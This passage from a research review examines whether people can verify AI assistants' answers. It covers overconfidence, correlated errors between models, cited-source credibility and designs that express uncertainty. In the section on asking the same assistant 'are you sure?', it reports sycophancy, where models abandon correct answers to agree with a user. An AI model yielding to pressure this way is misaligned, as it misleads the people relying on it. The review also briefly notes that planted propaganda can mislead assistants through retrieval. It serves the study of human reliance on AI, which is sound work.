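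Participants got an average of 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. They did better than a large earlier sample of people who worked without AI (9.5) and slightly worse than ChatGPT alone (13.7). They also overestimated ChatGPT, guessing it would get 17.7 right by itself. Much of their misplaced confidence may therefore have come from trusting the assistant too much rather than from an inflated view of their own reasoning.

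Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. This five-point difference was too small to help them much in deciding which answers to check. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, participants were about 81% sure of their answers, but only 65% of those answers were right. Their Brier score would have been no better than if they had given every answer a 65.

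Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which had its own comparison group without AI. Participants could earn money by estimating their scores accurately, so carelessness about the estimates is unlikely to explain the result.

In the first study, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes the researcher Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlation was only 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and it may not have caused the difference. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The same knowledge could help someone catch errors and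 still leave them too confident in answers whose errors they miss.

People don't always overestimate their performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, they underestimated their scores, by 0.9 questions in the group that had worked without AI and 0.5 in the group that had used it with no other intervention. Feedback designed to make people reflect on their own thinking did not significantly change the accuracy of their predictions. People might be more modest about an upcoming test than about work they have just finished with ChatGPT, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

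Neither project tested whether independent checking corrects these estimates. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, the average participant got seven of 20 answers wrong. A participant who thought 16 or 17 were right would expect to find only three or four mistakes, and might stop checking after finding that many.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tested the advice assistants commonly give. A direct test would randomize whether an assistant suggests checking, include both right and wrong answers, and measure users' confidence.

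| Study | What the researchers varied at random | Assistant's answers | Evidence of checking | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Tone, and whether the answer was right | Right and wrong | Pages visited | After answering |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources, explanations, and whether the answer was right | Right and wrong | Clicks on sources | After answering |
| Liao and Sundar | Verification feature and conversational style | Wrong only | Use of the feature | Credibility ratings of the misinformation |
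| Jones and colleagues | Track record and, in the third experiment, feedback | Right and wrong | None, since outside sources were off limits | Before and after the conversation |

The fairest comparison in such a trial would be between everyone who got the suggestion and everyone who didn't, whether or not they checked. Comparing people who checked with people who didn't would bring back self-selection. Asking participants for the probability that the answer is correct, before and after any check, would show whether calibration improved.

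Encouraging users to check answers would probably have a small effect on accuracy, even if checking works. Suppose encouragement raises the share of answers that people check from 20% to 30%, and each extra check raises the chance of a right final answer by 10 percentage points. Overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point. If about three-quarters of final answers were right without encouragement, a study would need roughly 30,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with a few hundred people and six or eight questions each would almost certainly miss it, but a company with millions of users could collect enough answers quickly.

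A third group could see a warning that the assistant makes mistakes, with no suggestion to check. If its members lost as much confidence as those who got the suggestion, but checked less and were less accurate, the suggestion group's extra accuracy would have come from checking. If the two groups did equally well, the suggestion would have worked only as a warning.

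## Does asking an AI count as independent verification?

A user who doubts an assistant's answer can ask the assistant whether it is sure, ask another assistant, or read the AI-written summary above a page of search results. None of these checks is fully independent, because each shares some of the original assistant's errors. Some share far more than others, though, and an accurate check can still be useful.

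### Asking the same assistant "are you sure?"

An assistant that reconsiders its own answer has the same training data and, unless it searches again, the same retrieved pages. It may also treat the user's doubt as a hint that the answer was wrong. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to favour agreement, which encourages models to yield when users challenge them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In an early experiment in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

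A change of answer can also be a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on their answers to multiple-choice exam questions and counted how often they corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones. The result depended on how much a model could write before giving its final answer. Qwen3-4B was right about 66% of the time at first. Challenging it made little difference to its accuracy when it could write only a few sentences, but raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points when it had room to reason. With room to reason, it corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and abandoned about 90 of its 660 right ones.

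Lee derives a simple rule from these rates. If c is the share of wrong answers a model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge raises accuracy only when:

accuracy before the challenge < c ÷ (c + k)

When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, the threshold was 76%. A model that responded to challenges in the same way but started at 95% accuracy would lose almost 11 percentage points. But better models may abandon right answers less often. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and the threshold rose to 93%.

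In the first set of questions, at most 62% of the changed answers were right, compared with at least 75% of the unchanged ones. A user could therefore be somewhat more confident in an answer the model kept, but had no good reason to assume that a changed answer was correct.

Current models seldom give in to pressure on plain facts. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, would accept a wrong answer when pressed over three turns. With extended reasoning switched off, the models ended up accepting it in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to solve. They mostly gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve anyway. With reasoning set to the maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in on these puzzles.

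Sycophancy is therefore a smaller problem than it once was for a question about a common painkiller. But a model that resists pressure can also stick to a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) retested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 81 trivia questions it had answered wrongly twice. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of the errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, but a user who is checking an answer doesn't know the correct one.

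Tran's results look much worse than Lee's, probably because the tasks differed. Lee's models could work through a problem again, while Tran's gave short factual answers and had already repeated each error. A model can redo a calculation, but thinking longer won't give it a fact it never learned.

Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each hard science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

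Pasting an answer into a new chat may catch some slips that the original conversation would miss. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often overlook errors in their own text but correct the same errors when the text appears to come from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing work in a separate session. A separate session may help a model catch faulty reasoning, but Tran's new chats suggest it does little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

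### Asking a second assistant

A second assistant was probably trained on much of the same public text as the first. Some wrong answers are also common among models, just as they are among people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

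Other researchers have measured how closely models' errors correlate, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on mathematics and general knowledge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had leading models judge which of two responses was better, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

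| Research | Correlation between different developers' models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.46 | 0.53 between models from one developer |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 | 0.40 between Gemini models |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |

In the estimation study, errors correlated at about 0.9 when the same model answered twice and about 0.6 when two different models answered. So asking a different model is a more independent check than asking the same one again. But choosing a model from another company seems to matter less than one might expect.

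A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of missed errors. If two assistants each have an error rate of p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

share of questions both get wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two AI assistants are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 2.2% of questions. When the first assistant is wrong, the second is also wrong 45% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

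In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a more general version of this formula to explain why choosing a different developer makes little difference. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered as much as the correlation between their errors, so a more accurate second assistant could be a better check than one that differs more from the first.

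Asking many assistants doesn't make their answers independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. Together, their answers carried about as much information as those of two independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would almost always have been right. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so agreement may be more reliable on clearer questions.

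On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no easy way to tell which one.

However, some evidence suggests that different models can make largely different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at only 0.12 across 62 questions, although those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. Models may also differ in many of the details they invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of invented modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared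 with 25% of other inventions. If an assistant invents a detail specific to one answer, a second assistant has a good chance of contradicting it.

The wording of the question also affects how independent the second answer is. Someone who writes "I'm fairly sure these two drugs are safe together, is that right?" gives the second assistant a view to agree with. Asking whether the drugs are safe together, without mentioning the first answer, removes that source of shared error.

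### AI summaries and the pages behind them

An AI summary above search results shares an assistant's errors mainly when both draw on the same pages. If the assistant searched the web, the summary may rest on the few pages it used, and the ordinary links below may lead to them too. Someone who checks Gemini against Google's AI Overviews is also comparing two products from the same developer. The summary doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, so it isn't biased toward defending or abandoning an answer given there, but the wording of the search can still introduce the user's assumptions.

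Two audits looked at what assistants cite. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. The researchers worded each question several ways, some as if by a person trying to verify the claim and others as if by a person who believed it. They then rated the cited websites, mostly using Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets.

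| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Chats citing at least one disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% |

Low-credibility sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so many chats still included at least one. The problem was worst in chats about climate change and the war in Ukraine. The assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war, roughly three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. Overall, the assistants cited slightly more low-credibility sources when the user seemed to believe the claim.

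GPT-5 did much better in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering. The share of credible sources rose from 70% to 86%, and the share of low-credibility ones fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. An assistant might cite propaganda to rebut it, so a citation doesn't show that it endorsed the page. But fact-checks of every claim already existed, which made the task easier than checking a new rumour.

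The second audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), put 712 questions about politics, the environment and health, including some about combining medicines, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The tool can make mistakes, and AI-generated text isn't necessarily false. But an AI-written page may repeat an error that the assistant's model is also prone to make. The page would then seem to confirm the answer to a user who opened the citation, even though both reflect the same flaw in how models learn.

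Planted material can mislead both the assistant and the person checking it. If a propaganda network fills a data void with copies of a false story, an assistant may retrieve several copies and repeat the claim. A user who then searches for the story may find the same copies. The assistant, its citations and the search results would agree because they share a single origin. Lateral reading could reveal who runs the sites.

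A lack of relevant sources can do similar damage without anyone intending it. If nobody has studied a rare drug combination, a search may return pages that discuss each drug separately. Tran found that a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent trivia errors, while a sentence without the answer corrected at most 16% and could overturn up to 70% of correct answers. Pages that are related to the question but don't answer it can therefore make an AI's answer worse while giving it a list of sources.

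### What AI checks do to people's judgement

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines. It labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, 20% as false, and the rest as unsure.

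Among people asked to judge accuracy, those who had to see the AI fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than those who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from −10.0 to +0.9). Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points.

Most of the harm came from two kinds of cases. Belief fell by about 13 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9 points for false headlines it was unsure about. Weighted by how often these cases occurred, the two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. People may have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline could well be true, since ChatGPT called most of the other false headlines false.

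Newer assistants should produce fewer such cases because they can search for recent news, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 often replied that it had no information about an event. In Vykopal and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of chats. But most of the damage in the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment came from true headlines, and the audit covered only debunked claims, so it doesn't show how often newer assistants reject true ones.

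Relying on an AI check may also affect how well people judge news without one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

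This fall is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started, but the researchers compared judgements made right after using the chatbot in week four with those made at the same point in the first session. People may have been tired, or still in the habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, but the change was not statistically significant (95% interval from −15.3 to +1.7).

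The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. Before the study, the researchers removed the six news items that the chatbot had misjudged, so the 21-point gain was measured with a chatbot that had judged every remaining item correctly. With those six items included, the gain would probably have been smaller.

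The study gives one reason to worry about calibration. According to MIT News, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes while performance declined. If so, they may have become more willing to trust their unaided judgement as it grew less reliable.

In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social media feed that showed credibility ratings from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beside the posts. Users could also open a chat for more explanation. The 31 participants rated posts about climate change from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). Their average rating was −1.20 before they had access to the AIs, −2.29 with access, and −1.98 on new posts after they lost access.

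All nine posts were misleading, so the lower ratings could reflect general scepticism. The researchers therefore avoid calling them better calibration. But participants cited evidence more often when they explained their ratings, even after the advisers were gone, which suggests that some had learned more than to doubt everything. The study had no comparison group, so practice could also have contributed.

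### A second assistant or a web search?

Even if a second assistant shares some of the first one's errors, it could still be a better check than a quick search without training, the alternative most users have, because it may be far more accurate. Suppose the first assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. The table compares two checks on it. One is a second assistant that is also right 95% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.42. The other is the user's own search from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time with independent errors.

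| Per 1,000 questions | Second assistant | User's own search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the check contradicts | 28 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers the check contradicts | 28 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Chance the first assistant is right if the check agrees | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Chance the first assistant is right if the check disagrees | 50% | 83% |

The search catches more errors, but it also contradicts 190 right answers. The second assistant contradicts far fewer, and half of its objections are justified, so its disagreement is a strong reason to look further.

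The comparison favors the search, because search results can share errors with assistants too. If the search repeated 70% of the first assistant's errors, as in an earlier example, it would catch only 15 of the 50 errors and still contradict 190 right answers. The second assistant would then catch more errors and contradict fewer right answers than the search.

Experiments give this argument some support. Searching without training made people more likely to believe recent false news. People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, while visiting ordinary websites made no detectable difference, although self-selection may explain that result. A direct test would randomly assign users to a second assistant or a web search and compare their accuracy and confidence.

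The case for asking a second assistant is strongest for settled facts and problems that a model can work through again. It is weaker for breaking news and subjects that propagandists target, because both assistants may retrieve the same bad pages. It also doesn't apply when a search leads to a good primary source. For the painkiller question, a second assistant's agreement should make the user a little more confident, but the official leaflet is more accurate than either assistant and less likely to share their errors.

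## Which designs do better than a general reminder to verify?

A good design would lead users to reject more of an assistant's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. It would also leave them more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Several designs have reduced overreliance in experiments, but some may also have made people reject good advice. Few researchers have measured whether users' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

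### A reminder, highlighting and an implied answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs with plain advice. About 400 Americans answered two hard logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. Another group's advice had highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third group's advice argued for an answer without stating it.

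On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With an implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

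The general reminder did best of the three designs. It was the only one that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs, although the drop for the reminder was only borderline significant. With highlighting and implied answers, they also seemed to follow right advice less often, but those changes could be due to chance.

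That result is weaker than it looks. It only just reached significance (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and no design improved the ratio on the jar questions. They had also asked participants not to consult other sources, so the reminder can't have worked by getting people to verify anything. Perhaps it made them read the advice more critically. A similar warning made no difference to the medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial.

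Whether the other two designs would help depends on how often the assistant is right. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but they also followed right advice 14 points less often. If those figures are accurate, highlighting improves decisions only when less than 56% of the advice that people disagree with is right. The threshold for the implied answer is 70%.

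On the jar questions, people who got an implied answer had to finish the calculation themselves. Only 57% of them moved their estimate at all towards unhelpful advice, compared with 85% of the group given plain advice, but fewer also moved towards helpful advice (67% compared with 91%). They took nearly twice as long over the advice as the plain-advice group, relative to the time spent on their first answers.

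No design made people's confidence better calibrated on both tasks. On the logic questions, confidence in all the groups rose more when people had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. The reminder helped somewhat, since people in that group who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong. On the jar questions, only the implied answer led to larger gains in confidence after good decisions.

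### Wording that matches the chance of being right

A reminder that appears under every answer can't help users tell which answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that models often have information about how reliable an answer is but don't convey it in the answer. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right, and compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

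One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, a difference called the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

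In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw all three kinds of wording whether the model was confident or not. To simulate an honest assistant, the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the research describes the wording as linked to that confidence, but the link was made only in the analysis. Nobody used an assistant whose wording was consistently honest, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on it.

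The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one, so the matched wording may be most useful for deciding what to look up.

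Misleading confidence labels can do harm. In the 2026 study *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice (high for right, low for wrong), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. With misleading labels, people also followed wrong advice and rejected right advice more often.

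These figures describe two extremes. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will sometimes be wrong when its confidence is high, so a real system would fall between them. Everyone also saw the same label on a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gap.

How much it helps to mark answers as doubtful depends on how well the marks pick out errors. Suppose an assistant is right on 95 of 100 answers. A user who is 95% sure of each one has a Brier score of 0.0475. Now suppose the assistant marks ten answers as doubtful, including four of its five errors. If the user is 60% sure of the marked answers and 98.9% sure of the rest, the score improves to 0.034. If the assistant instead marked ten answers at random and the user reacted the same way, the score would worsen to 0.061.

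### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested uncertain wording with 404 people who could look things up. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that answered four correctly. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers added these phrases at random, so the phrases gave no clue about which answers were wrong.

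Overall, people were right 63.9% of the time when the AI never expressed uncertainty and 72.8% when it sometimes did so in the first person. With the impersonal wording, they were right 67.9% of the time, but this increase was not statistically significant. The next table splits these results by whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

| What people saw | Final answers right when the AI was right | Final answers right when the AI was wrong |
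|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without the phrase | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with the phrase | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without the phrase | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with the phrase | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, the phrase lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if an answer has a 74% chance of being right. If the chance is 95%, the phrase would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. The impersonal phrase would help only if the chance is below about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they suggest that an assistant should express doubt only about answers whose chance of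 being right is well below its usual accuracy. A higher threshold could make sense for questions about medicines, where accepting a wrong answer may be much worse than briefly doubting a right one.

People in the experiment's first-person group said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. They were also slightly less confident in their final answers after seeing the phrase. Kim, Liao and colleagues do not report whether confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

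Expressing uncertainty honestly may make an assistant somewhat less popular. People who saw a system express uncertainty in the first person were less willing to use it, and participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated low-confidence advice as less useful.

### Warnings about particular weaknesses

Developers sometimes know that a system does badly on a certain kind of question. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether it helps to tell users. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and others saw the suggestions with a warning about the kinds of item where the AI was right only 20% or 40% of the time. For example, some were told that the AI often confused two bird species.

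On the review and bird tasks, people with both the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings, but with about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

The warnings worked best where people could correct the AI's mistakes themselves. With two kinds of woodpecker, people did worse with the AI's suggestions than without them, and the warning removed the harm. A warning that the AI was weak on short hotel reviews made no clear difference, probably because people were poor at spotting fake reviews themselves.

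Cabrera and colleagues also think the warnings made people rely more on the AI for items without one, but they report no significant difference from people who had the AI alone. Greater reliance would have been sensible in this study, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. It could be dangerous elsewhere if a developer overlooked a weakness and users took the lack of a warning to mean that the AI was reliable.

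A warning can also mark a single doubtful detail. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 tended to get one car's cargo space wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of down. In the comparison with that car, 47% of the people using the AI chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using a search engine.

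The second experiment tested colouring doubtful figures red, with 120 people using the older GPT-3. On the comparison where the AI tended to err, accuracy rose from 26% without colours to 53% with red, and to 58% when green also marked the more certain figures. Accuracy on the two routine comparisons stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the colours increased underreliance. The researchers did not ask how confident people were in their choices.

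Most of the gain came from people who asked the AI again. But Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct figures for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison, so a second question was almost certain to correct the error. An ordinary assistant might well repeat it. The experiment shows that a precise warning can prompt a check, but it overstates how reliable that check would usually be.

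This may explain why highlighting worked better here than in Bo and colleagues' experiment. A user who sees a car's cargo space in red has one fact to look up. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the red words were part of a logical argument and didn't point to a fact to look up, and participants weren't supposed to look anything up.

### Making users decide first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can use the advice, for example by delaying it or requiring them to answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance on AI.

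Deciding on an answer before seeing the assistant's has a clear advantage in principle, because the user's answer is more independent. Users who see the assistant's answer first may persuade themselves that it is right. If the two answers differ, the user also knows what to check.

Answering first isn't enough by itself, however. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the assistant's advice, and the group with plain advice still followed wrong advice 56% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show how much answering first helped. People's first answers to the logic questions were also right only 36% of the time, so a disagreement with the assistant was weak evidence that the assistant was wrong.

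Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's answer takes time and may lead them to rely too little on the AI, since people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. It also suits some questions better than others. A student can attempt a logic problem before asking for help, but someone who asks about two medicines may only be able to guess.

### Coaching people while they search

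Classroom training often comes long before people need it, so some researchers have tried coaching people during a search. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that taught users how to evaluate sources but did not answer their medical questions. They randomly assigned 261 people to ordinary search results, results with an AI summary, or results with both the summary and the chatbot. They designed the summary to give a wrong answer if people searched for the question directly.

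| | Search results only | With AI summary | With AI summary and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

People who saw the misleading summary were much less accurate than those with ordinary results, but almost as confident. Accuracy was 9 points higher with the chatbot than with the summary alone, so the chatbot may have helped, but the study was too small to reliably distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

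The chatbot also took time away from checking. People who used it spent about three minutes on the conversation, usually before they searched, and fewer than half of the group given the chatbot went on to open a search result. Some wanted an answer and resented the chatbot's questions. One person wrote, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it had made them think.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall Find*, then tried a lighter approach, showing short tips beside ordinary search results when the tips were likely to be useful. After the first search, for instance, a tip suggested one-click queries that added terms such as "systematic review". Users who hadn't opened a result within 20 seconds saw a tip explaining why they should.

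Among 170 people, those with the tips ran more searches (an average of 1.96 versus 1.12) and viewed about twice as many results (2.64 versus 1.30). Their accuracy was about the same (73.0% versus 73.2%). The researchers report gains on harder questions and losses on easy ones, where everyone without the tips had been right, but few people answered each question. The tips got people to check more, but, as with the training in Germany, the extra checking did little for their judgement.

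### Rewriting the reminder for one answer

Suppose the painkiller in the earlier example is ibuprofen and the blood pressure tablet is ramipril. The assistant has answered that they are safe together, and that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. A general reminder would be:

> Please verify this information.

A more specific one could be:

> I'm not sure that ibuprofen is safe to take with ramipril. The patient leaflet for ramipril should cover this, or you can ask a pharmacist. To look it up, you could search for "taking ramipril and ibuprofen together".

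Some parts of this version have better support than others.

| Part of the reminder | Support |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | Tested. First-person doubt raised accuracy in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment |
| The particular claim in doubt | Partly tested. Spatharioti and colleagues marked doubtful figures in colour, but did not describe the doubt in words |
| The kind of source that would settle it | Mostly inference. A check helps more if the source is reliable and independent of the assistant |
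| A neutral search | Inference. Leung and Urminsky found that one-sided search terms shifted people's beliefs |

The search terms avoid both "safe" and "dangers" because either could bring up one-sided pages. Even "interaction", the usual medical term, hints at a problem. A ready-made query also saves effort, but not everyone will use it. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, 17 of the 43 people who opened the tip about better searches clicked on a suggested query.

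None of these experiments tested the whole message. It could fail if users took the mention of a leaflet as a sign that the assistant had read it, much as people trust answers with links they never open. It could also make users too wary of a correct answer.

Most of the evidence also comes from simulated systems or models released between 2020 and 2024, and the researchers often arranged for half the answers to be wrong. Current assistants are right far more often on many questions, so expressing doubt about every answer would now do more harm than it did in those experiments. A reminder like this one should appear rarely. That requires the assistant to identify its own doubtful answers, but in Kelly and colleagues' tests, current models usually committed to an answer even when they were wrong.
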